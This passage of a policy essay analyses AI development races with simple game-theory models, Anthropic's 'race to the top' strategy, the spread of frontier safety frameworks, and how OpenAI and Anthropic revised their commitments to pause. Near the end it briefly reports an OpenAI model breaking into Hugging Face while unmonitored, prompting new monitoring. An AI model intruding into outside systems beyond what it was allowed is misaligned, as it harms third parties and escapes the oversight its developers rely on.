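If the Chinese companies keep up a constant speed, American companies can slow down until their lead is gone, and the time they gain equals the length of that lead. Suppose the American companies lead by eight months and slow to half their normal speed. Their lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts 16 months. In that time they make eight months' worth of normal progress, which gives safety researchers eight extra months. If they slow to three-quarters of their normal speed, the lead lasts 32 months, but they still gain only eight months. The extra year or two that Amodei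 hopes for would therefore require a lead of a year or two.

The American lead would last longer if Chinese companies slowed down too. This could happen because followers learn from leaders, by reading their research or by training on the output of their models. If Chinese companies slowed to three-quarters speed when American ones slowed to half, an eight-month lead would last 32 months and give the American companies 16 extra months to do the same work. The United States could also slow China by other means. Amodei wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has both the tools to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

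But export controls may also increase enmity between the United States and China. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. If controls raised the lead from 0.4 to 0.48 but also raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, safety would fall slightly, from 0.5 to 0.48. Nobody can measure these quantities for the two countries, so the model can't show whether the controls are wise, only that a longer lead doesn't automatically make the race safer.

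On the day the first essay appeared, David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others in Silicon Valley objected that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Berkowitz notes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. The objection is strong against a long slowdown by one side, but weaker against a slowdown shorter than the companies' lead, because they would still be ahead at the end.

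Exposure also matters more if the worst outcome is China getting powerful AI first, because falling behind would then be a disaster. It matters less if the worst outcome is AI that nobody can control, since winning the race wouldn't protect the winner. In the stag hunt, suppose both sides believe that racing together is worth 1 rather than 4. The trust threshold falls from two-thirds to one-third, because a player that is careful alone gives up very little. China's leaders would have the same reason to be careful if they believed this.

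Amodei's third step depends on persuading rivals outside the agreement. In the follow-up essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House has arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each side tell an accident from an attack, which is useful if one misread event can lead to escalating distrust. But it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI, and verifying such a limit inside another country's data centres would be far harder than placing evaluators at a willing American company.

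### Who gains from a slower race

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was just another attempt at capture.

Other critics, who want more regulation than Sacks does, also distrust the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial races make AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026),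 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

The companies had selfish reasons to endorse safety. Berkowitz suggests that doing so may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Members of Congress were demanding action before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

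Some evidence suggests otherwise. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for a weak federal law to replace stricter state laws and for protection from lawsuits, and Amodei asks for neither. Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That could be expensive for OpenAI if safety was the real reason, though companies also delay going public when they expect a poor price.

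The effects of the rules matter more than the motives behind them. A rule that limits how much each company can improve its models in a year tends to keep the companies in their present order, which benefits the leader. If the rule instead requires any model above a certain level of ability to wait until it passes an outside test, it stops the leader first and gives the others time to catch up. The second rule would probably burden Anthropic more than the first. Lawmakers who fear regulatory capture could therefore choose the second kind and let someone other than the companies decide what counts as a pass.

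The companies also can't easily do what Sacks challenged them to do. A company that slows down alone risks losing its customers, and an agreement to slow down together without the government could bring another lawsuit like the one in California.

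## Anthropic's "race to the top" and how it differs from the 2019 argument

Companies might also make each other more careful without any agreement, if being careful helped them compete. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Askell and colleagues mostly treat competition as pressure to cut safety work, while Anthropic hopes to turn it into pressure to do more of it.

### How Anthropic came to use the phrase

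Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year, according to Perrigo's 2024 Time profile, *Inside Anthropic*. In a 2023 Fortune interview, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, Amodei said the group left because they believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give them good values. He did not mention the 2019 paper or any plan to change how rivals behaved.

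Part of the later theory appears in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a Future of Life Institute conversation from March 2022. Amodei said that laws probably work best when they formalise practices that companies, academics and non-profits have already found to be good. A careful company could therefore influence the law by working out those practices early.

Anthropic was using the phrase "race to the top" in print by 19 September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, though people there may have used it earlier. The policy ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities and implicitly requires the company to pause training if its safeguards fall behind. Anthropic hoped that other leading developers adopting the same standard would create a race to the top "where competitive incentives are directly channeled into solving safety problems".

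Suppose a standard requires three developers to finish the same security work before they train their next models. A developer that finishes in four months can start training two months before one that takes six, so each has a commercial reason to become good at security. But a fourth developer that hasn't adopted the standard can start immediately. This version of the race to the top therefore needs a common rule, which makes it quite close to the safety floor in the 2019 paper.

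Amodei repeated the hope at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). He wanted companies and countries to build on each other's policies, and called the policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

Anthropic's statement of its values, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, describes a more competitive process. It defines the race to the top as a dynamic in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". Anthropic would keep raising the standard and push others to match it. The statement adds that "the market agrees" about the importance of reliable and secure systems, so customers create the pressure that a common rule creates in the 2023 policy. In an interview covered by Fortune (2025), Amodei combined the two ideas, saying that companies would compete to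 build safer systems and that Anthropic had published the first scaling policy to set an example.

### Four claims behind the theory

The "race to the top" theory depends on four claims: that someone will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does; that a careful company can stay among the leaders; that its care will attract customers, staff and the attention of regulators; and that its rivals will copy its safety practices.

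*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's position a "calculated bet". Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front. Amodei writes of AI progress in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it."

Critics ask why a company that fears powerful AI doesn't stop building it. A July 2023 New York Times article, quoted in *NY Times Feature on Anthropic*, raised this question after a leaked document suggested that Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the best model of the time. Amodei answered in a later essay that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast.

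Any single company may be right that AI is coming anyway. But if five companies each build because the other four will, each is right about the others, and all five build even if every one of them would rather have waited. The claim therefore partly describes a collective action problem. It also leaves out timing. If a new company brings a dangerous system forward by six months, everyone has six months less to prepare.

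The claim that a careful company can stay among the leaders has held up better. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model available to the public, and Anthropic was still releasing leading models in November 2026. The usual worry is that a company has to please investors and sell more of its product to pay for training, which may make it less careful. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that he expected the leading models of 2024 to cost about $1 billion each.

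Anthropic replies that it chose a legal structure to protect its mission. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board can weigh the public good against profit. Daniela Amodei, its president, told the Future of Life Institute that shareholders could not successfully sue if the company held back an unsafe model to do more research. A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic also elects part of the board. These arrangements allow the company to put safety first but don't force it to, and Perrigo found it unclear whether the public could sue the board for failing to. Anthropic's success shows that a company known for caution can keep up, but it is much harder to tell how much caution it has given up to do so.

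Jack Clark, who had signed OpenAI's 2019 blog post, made the claim about customers most boldly. He told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". The claim has some support. Many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses that wanted a model that wouldn't make things up or behave unpredictably, as Amodei told Fortune in 2023.

Those businesses were paying for protection from harm to themselves. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives an example of a safeguard that mainly protects other people. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, they account for close to 5% of the running cost. A company that spent $2 billion a year running such models could save about $100 million by removing the classifiers, and few customers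 would notice.

Staff and regulators may care about such safeguards even if customers don't. If a company's reputation attracts better researchers, it gets some return on its spending. Amodei also points out that Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold in a year when it argued for AI regulation and export controls, positions that were sometimes at odds with government policy. This suggests that the company could take these positions and still grow, though its value might have risen as much without them.

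Finally, rivals have to copy the careful company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published policies similar to Anthropic's, but Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, doubts that this proves much. Dubach argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor, and that large developers facing the same regulatory pressure may have arrived at similar policies independently.

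The argument about stronger competitors seems wrong for practices that win customers, since companies often copy a successful rival. It is more plausible for practices that only cost money. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that rivals developed their policies independently of Anthropic. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR, with originating the framework behind its own policy, so rivals could have taken the idea from ARC Evals.

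Copied promises may also be weak. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, told Perrigo that the companies had set up a process that "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Anthropic answers that it never meant voluntary policies to be the last step, and that even if rivals copied them half-heartedly, governments could adopt the best parts and make them binding.

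### When one careful company is enough

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept testing it instead of releasing it, partly because Amodei didn't want to start a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei told Perrigo that the decision to hold Claude back resembled a prisoner's dilemma, because the market rewards companies for taking risks. He wanted to change the industry "so there is no prisoner's dilemma".

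In the 2019 paper's payoff table, this means raising b, the payoff for being careful alone, and lowering c, the payoff for cutting corners while the rival is careful. Take the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1. Suppose that when only one company is careful, some customers and staff move to it from the careless one. If this shifts a payoff of g from the careless company to the careful one, b becomes g and c becomes 5 − g. The payoffs a and d stay the same, because customers and staff have no reason to move when both companies are equally careful.

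| Shift to the careful company (g) | Careful alone (b) | Careless against a careful rival (c) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Both companies cut corners |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | One company can afford to be careful, but its rival doesn't copy it |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Both companies are careful |

If g is above 1, a company facing a careless rival does better by being careful, because it gets more than the 1 it would get by being careless too. But the rival copies it only if g is above 2, because below that the rival gets more than 3 by staying careless. When g is between 1 and 2, the company stays careful but the rival doesn't copy it. Anthropic's commercial success is therefore evidence mainly about b. Showing that rivals have a reason to copy Anthropic would require evidence that they lose money, staff or influence when they are less careful.

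Trust also works differently in this game. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, the expected advantage of being careful is g − 1 − p. At g = 2.5 this is positive whatever p is, so the companies don't need to trust each other. At g = 1.5 it is positive only if p is below one-half. A company that trusts its rival to be careful would then cut corners itself, so the trust-building measures that Askell and colleagues recommend could backfire.

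A careful company has an easier task in a stag hunt. With the earlier payoffs of 8 for mutual care and 6 for cutting corners against a careful rival, the rival already does best by being careful too. If one company goes first and its rival can see this, both can end up careful even if customers are indifferent. But the rival has to believe that the first company's care is real and will last, and it will cut corners if its confidence is below the two-thirds trust threshold. A public safety policy can help by giving the rival evidence of that care, much as openness does in the 2019 paper.

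### Whether Anthropic made the race worse

The most serious objection to Anthropic's strategy is that it added another company to the race, since its founders left OpenAI and built a competitor. Askell and colleagues argue that close competition at the front makes cooperation harder, because each company gains more by cutting corners and has less reason to trust the others to be careful. As an example of how to avoid this, they cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was ahead and to assist it instead.

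Anthropic's founders may also have left OpenAI with some distrust of its leaders. One person who spoke with Amodei in 2020 told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who led OpenAI. Amodei declined to comment when asked whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI. The evidence is thin, but if it is right, the founding of Anthropic made the race closer between people who already had little trust in each other. Askell and colleagues expect both closeness and distrust to make a race worse.

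A new company can still reduce the danger if it changes what its rivals do. Suppose two careless developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful developer with a 1% chance of causing one joins them. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe if the three risks are independent.

| Situation | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two careless companies, no newcomer | 19.0% |
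| A careful newcomer that changes nothing else | 19.8% |
| Its arrival makes the race closer and raises each rival's risk to 12% | 23.3% |
| The race is closer, but one rival becomes as careful as the newcomer | 13.8% |
| Both rivals become as careful as the newcomer | 3.0% |

In this example, the newcomer's own caution is not enough to justify its entry, because entering makes the race closer and the world slightly more dangerous unless another developer copies that caution. If even one does, the gain in safety outweighs the danger from the closer race. The result would change if the newcomer also sped up AI progress, since everyone would have less time to learn how to control powerful systems.

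The events of 2022 support Amodei to some extent. Others started a race while Anthropic held back, so Anthropic can't have been the only cause. Perrigo writes that holding back probably cost the company billions of dollars, and Amodei thought it was the right decision but "not totally clear-cut". The episode doesn't show whether Anthropic sped up the race later, when it began releasing some of the most capable models itself, and nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have gone without Anthropic.

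A commenter on Amodei's summit remarks made the related point that companies could race to the top on safety measures and still race to build AI with human-level abilities. The same applies to the safety floor in the 2019 paper, which doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

### How much the two arguments share

The 2019 paper already contains part of the theory behind the race to the top. Askell and colleagues count customers' preference for safe products among the incentives to cooperate. They doubt that this pressure is strong enough in AI, while Clark's bet works only if it is. They therefore disagree largely about how customers behave, and the same payoff table can describe both views.

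Askell and colleagues want to keep safety work out of the competition, while Anthropic wants companies to compete on it. Competing on safety gives a company a reason to go beyond the minimum, which a safety floor doesn't. It also avoids most of the antitrust trouble, because a company can try to be safer than its rivals without making any agreement with them. But if useful safety methods win customers, companies have a reason to keep those methods to themselves. Amodei's answer is to publish, and Fortune's 2025 article describes him as openly sharing Anthropic's safety research. However, a company that publishes its methods gives up some of the commercial advantage that was supposed to reward it for being careful.

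In the 2019 argument, each company needs good reason to think the others will be careful. Anthropic can begin without that assurance, provided customers and staff reward it enough. If rivals don't follow, it needs either a larger reward or some way to penalise them.

Clark's and Askell's moves to Anthropic suggest a connection between the two arguments but don't prove that one led to the other. Askell and colleagues refer only to a race to the bottom. "Race to the top" was already a common phrase, and the Obama administration had used it to name a schools grant programme. Amodei's account of why he left OpenAI is about how to build and train models, not how companies can cooperate.

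Clark's own emphasis changed. In 2019 he signed a post warning that competition could lead companies to rush out products with less safety work. By 2024 he was telling Perrigo that whenever he saw competition, he thought "Cool. Bring it on." The two statements are compatible if safer products sell better. Clark may have come to believe this, or he may have been speaking as an executive of a company that needed it to be true.

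### Amodei's move towards legislation

By January 2026 Amodei was less confident that one company's example would be enough. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still calls it a "no-brainer" for companies to act voluntarily and encourage others to follow. In a footnote he hopes for a race to the top in which companies publish documents like Claude's constitution and try to make them good. But he also expects the commercial race to intensify, making it harder to focus on the danger of AI acting on its own. He writes that for that problem "the only solution is legislation".

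Some other companies use classifiers too, but when Amodei wrote, nothing required a company to keep them. He feared a prisoner's dilemma in which companies removed them to save money, and wrote that no single company could solve this by acting voluntarily. He was also troubled by some companies' negligence about the sexualisation of children in their models, which made him doubt that they would handle harder risks well. The least careful company can endanger everyone even if the best ones have excellent practices.

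This is a considerable concession to the 2019 argument. Customers may reward Anthropic for a reliable product, but Amodei no longer expects them to make every developer pay for safeguards that protect people who aren't its customers. The laws he wanted in January were still modest. They would first require companies to disclose their tests and the problems they found, then add stricter rules as the evidence of danger grew.

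In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei went further and called for mandatory outside tests and for the government to have the power to block releases. He compared the most advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and used the Federal Aviation Administration as his example. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

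This time Amodei gave a different reason, arguing that the risks had become clear, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage advanced models could do to computer security. So commercial pressure explains only part of his move towards legislation, and better evidence of the dangers explains much of the rest.

The proposal brought him closer to Askell and colleagues, who had argued that outside pressure is probably what stops drug companies from racing to the bottom. One of his options for carrying out the tests was a "regulatory markets" approach. Hadfield and Clark had used that name in 2019 for their scheme of licensed private regulators.

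In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones slowed down. He saw room only for a slight slowdown, made possible by export controls on chips. But in September he asked his competitors to help slow AI development.

Legislation and a race to the top can support each other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if customers don't reward care, the expected penalty under a law must exceed 2 to make both companies careful. If customers and staff shift 1.5 to the careful company, a careless rival gains only 0.5 by not copying it, so any expected penalty above 0.5 is enough.

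## Whether rivals followed: safety frameworks and conditional promises

Anthropic's theory is about what its rivals do, so its own conduct can't show whether a race to the top is happening. A safety practice counts as evidence only if other companies adopt it because a competitor did, and keep it when it becomes a burden. It is easy to see whether a practice has spread but harder to see why, and nobody can tell whether a company will keep a burdensome practice until it becomes burdensome.

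The best test so far is the spread of safety frameworks, meaning published policies like Anthropic's that tie a developer's safeguards to its models' dangerous abilities.

### How the frameworks spread

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and four days later 16 companies make the Seoul commitments |
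| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes a full version |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 begins to require frameworks from large developers |

The Seoul commitments came from a summit hosted by the South Korean and British governments. The 16 companies included the leading American developers and Zhipu AI of China, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

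By the end of 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. Some signatories never did, but the practice had clearly spread.

### Imitation, governments and shared staff

OpenAI may have had reasons other than imitation for publishing its framework three months after Anthropic's. It had already announced in October 2023 that it was writing such a policy, and the British government had asked the leading developers to publish theirs before its summit that November. Both companies also drew on ARC Evals, which originated the idea and had tested models for both. Its head had worked at OpenAI.

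The timing of the later frameworks suggests that governments prompted them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published within about ten days, around the Paris deadline. If they had been copying Anthropic to win customers or staff, they would have had no reason to wait 17 months and then publish at about the same time.

The law now requires some of what developers had promised voluntarily. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's and the European Union's rules, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its own policy. Separating the documents may make the more ambitious promises legally unenforceable, since California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under that law.

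Amodei offers more direct evidence of imitation. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because good researchers are scarce and their reasons for refusing a job are hard to ignore. But Amodei doesn't name the practices, and he has an interest in believing that his strategy works. The effect should also be strongest for practices that candidates can see from outside the company.

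Embedded evaluators are a clearer case, because Altman pledged to admit them on the same day Amodei did. But OpenAI's first arrangements fell short of that pledge, so Anthropic's example probably influenced the leading companies' promises more than their actions.

### How the frameworks compare

If companies were racing to the top, their frameworks should contain each other's best ideas. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process.

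The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic at the top. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, 17 percentage points more than Anthropic. Almost none of the companies had set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specified which AI abilities would lead them to pause development.

The study graded documents rather than conduct, and AI companies may have good reasons to differ from other industries, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. The gap between 35% and 52% is harder to excuse, because every practice behind the higher figure already appeared in some AI company's framework.

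For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including their safety frameworks, their testing and how much they share with the public. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers all got some form of D. Although the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and letter grades depend heavily on the graders, the pattern suggests that Anthropic's closest rivals have kept up with it on safety while others have not.

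Both comparisons came out before the companies' large policy changes of 2026. By then, promises conditional on what rivals do had also spread among the frameworks. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it noted that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have such clauses too.

### Promises that depend on rivals

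A conditional promise binds a company only while its rivals behave in a certain way. Such a promise can deter a rival from cutting corners, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the rival would lose the benefit of the company's caution.

Conditional promises work best between two companies that can see what the other is doing. With six companies, a single careless developer can release the other five from their promises, even if none of the five wanted to cut corners. Companies usually can't tell how their rivals are behaving, so it matters a lot what each promise requires in that case.

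| Promise | What triggers it | What the company then does | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A careful rival is close to building general AI first | Stops competing and assists the rival | Keeps competing |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Keeps its safeguards |
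| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead | Delays until it can make a strong case for safety | Need not delay |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All the relevant rivals have strong safety measures | Matches or exceeds them, delaying if necessary | Need not delay |

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of artificial general intelligence (AGI) development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

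This promise rewards a rival for being careful. In the two-team race of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8 can raise its safety level only to 0.25, because the follower would overtake a safer leader. If the follower is certain to step aside, the leader can choose complete safety.

Even a doubtful promise would help in that model. If the leader chooses complete safety and the follower keeps its promise, the outcome is worth 1 to the leader. If the follower breaks its promise, it wins with a system that works almost 80% of the time, which is worth about 0.16 to the leader. Staying at a safety level of 0.25 is worth 0.25. The leader therefore does better by choosing complete safety if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the follower will keep its promise.

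OpenAI took the promise seriously for some years. Its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the promise, along with a cap on investors' returns that OpenAI later dropped, as part of a structure to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that did not include the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the promise in it.

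The promise's status is unclear. OpenAI left the text in place but stopped repeating it, and a rival would be unwise to rely on it. Altman's stated reason for talking less about AGI also bears on the promise. He compares AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wants to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. If no single project is supposed to reach AGI first, OpenAI would have no leading project to assist.

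The promise would have been hard to act on anyway. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for assistance, but OpenAI would have to concede that Anthropic was both ahead and careful, and OpenAI's investors would not want it to concede either point. An agreement to stop competing with the market leader would also risk an antitrust case. These problems were smaller in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no products to sell.

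### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. If another developer creates such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area.

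It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own precautions can achieve. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from another company's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help. Fortune (2025) reported objections to the clause from critics including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

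The clause doesn't let OpenAI lower its safeguards merely because it expects rivals to cut corners, which makes it better in that respect than its critics might suggest. OpenAI's safeguards must also stay stronger than its rival's, which limits how far standards can fall. Suppose six companies have safeguards at level 8 out of 10, and one drops to level 3. If the other five had the same clause, they could fall to level 4, but no lower unless someone fell below 3.

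That would still be a large fall, and the least careful company would have caused it. The test about overall risk might not prevent it either, because each company judges only its own change. Suppose the careless company's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of four others adds a 1% chance by relaxing its safeguards. Each of the four could argue that it added little risk, but together they would raise the total to about 13.5%.

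The clause probably does little to deter rivals from cutting corners. A rival that does so to gain a few months may already have its lead by the time OpenAI has rigorously confirmed it, and OpenAI says only that it "could" respond. The clause seems more likely to let corner-cutting spread than to prevent it, though it would spread slowly and in public.

### What happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause

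Anthropic made the strongest promise of the three, so its revisions matter most. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original duty to pause, which had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly.

| Version | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
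| 2.0, October 2024 | Don't train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, though Anthropic might lower them if a rival ignored equivalent ones |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The same, but the security standard then in use no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, adding that Anthropic may also pause in other situations |

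The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of users, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to them. That may be right, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

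Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) went much further, separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter. For the most advanced systems, Anthropic thinks each developer should show that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

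The two remaining duties to delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, apply only to "highly capable" models. The policy defines these as models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. For such models, Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

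Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, keeping only a narrower duty that depends on its rivals. In other cases, it said that it "would strongly consider pausing". In a close race with one careless competitor, the situation that most worried Askell and colleagues, the policy lets Anthropic alone decide whether to pause.

Anthropic's stated reason was almost word for word the 2019 argument. The policy attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Apart from competition, Anthropic also considered its old lists of required safeguards too rigid.

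The policy adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic loosened its promise based on what it expected its rivals to do, before any of them had done it. This is some of the most direct evidence for the 2019 argument, but a company can weaken its promises without taking less care over safety.

Defenders and critics disagree about whether the promise was ever firm. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The insider accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replying on the forum LessWrong reports that Anthropic employees had described the policy in exactly those terms more than a dozen times, and had invited the critic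 to hold the company to it.

The insider is right that the text contained the warnings. But trust depends on what people believed, and employees had encouraged them to believe more than the text supported. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. He asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. Doubts like these start a spiral of distrust, whereas a race to the top depends on the leader encouraging others to follow.

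### Whether the new promise is better

Anthropic's conditions can reasonably be defended. A company that pauses whatever its rivals do gives them no reason to be careful, and may lose its influence for nothing. When Anthropic has a clear lead, it can be careful even if its rivals aren't, so a duty to delay does it less harm. By promising to match its rivals when they are careful, Anthropic assures them that it won't exploit their restraint.

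The policy's weakness is that Anthropic must match its rivals only if it has "strong evidence" about all of those that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model. Suppose there are four such rivals, and strong evidence means being 90% sure that all four are careful. If their behaviour is independent, Anthropic would have to be about 97% sure of each, which is hard when companies keep much of their work secret. And if every developer adopted the same rule, they could all be left waiting for proof from the others.

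OpenAI's adjustment clause resembles tit for tat, because it keeps safeguards in place until someone proves that a rival has gone without them. Anthropic's clause, by contrast, requires a delay only once someone proves that its rivals are careful. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because delaying a model is a greater burden than keeping safeguards on it. But developers usually can't be sure how careful their rivals are, and in that situation OpenAI's wording protects more than Anthropic's.

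Anthropic's policy also puts a limited version of the race to the top in writing. If a rival adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at comparable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. It doesn't promise to delay a model for this purpose, so the clause covers the improvements that are easiest for companies to copy.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outsiders review some of these reports. The April revisions gave the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board a say in choosing the reviewers. This could help rivals see how careful Anthropic is, which they need to know to respond to a conditional promise, but Anthropic can't supply the same evidence about them.

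### What companies did when care became expensive

The events of 2026 tested the companies' conduct more than the wording of their commitments. In August OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused work on it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also suspended about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

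In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and set stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had therefore followed its framework even though doing so delayed a valuable product, if only for weeks. It didn't cite a less careful rival to justify an exception. But a breach had just embarrassed it in public, so this is better evidence that an accident can make a developer more careful than that a competitor's example can.

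Anthropic's record that autumn is mixed. A week after Amodei called for slower progress, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of Astra. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that include alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

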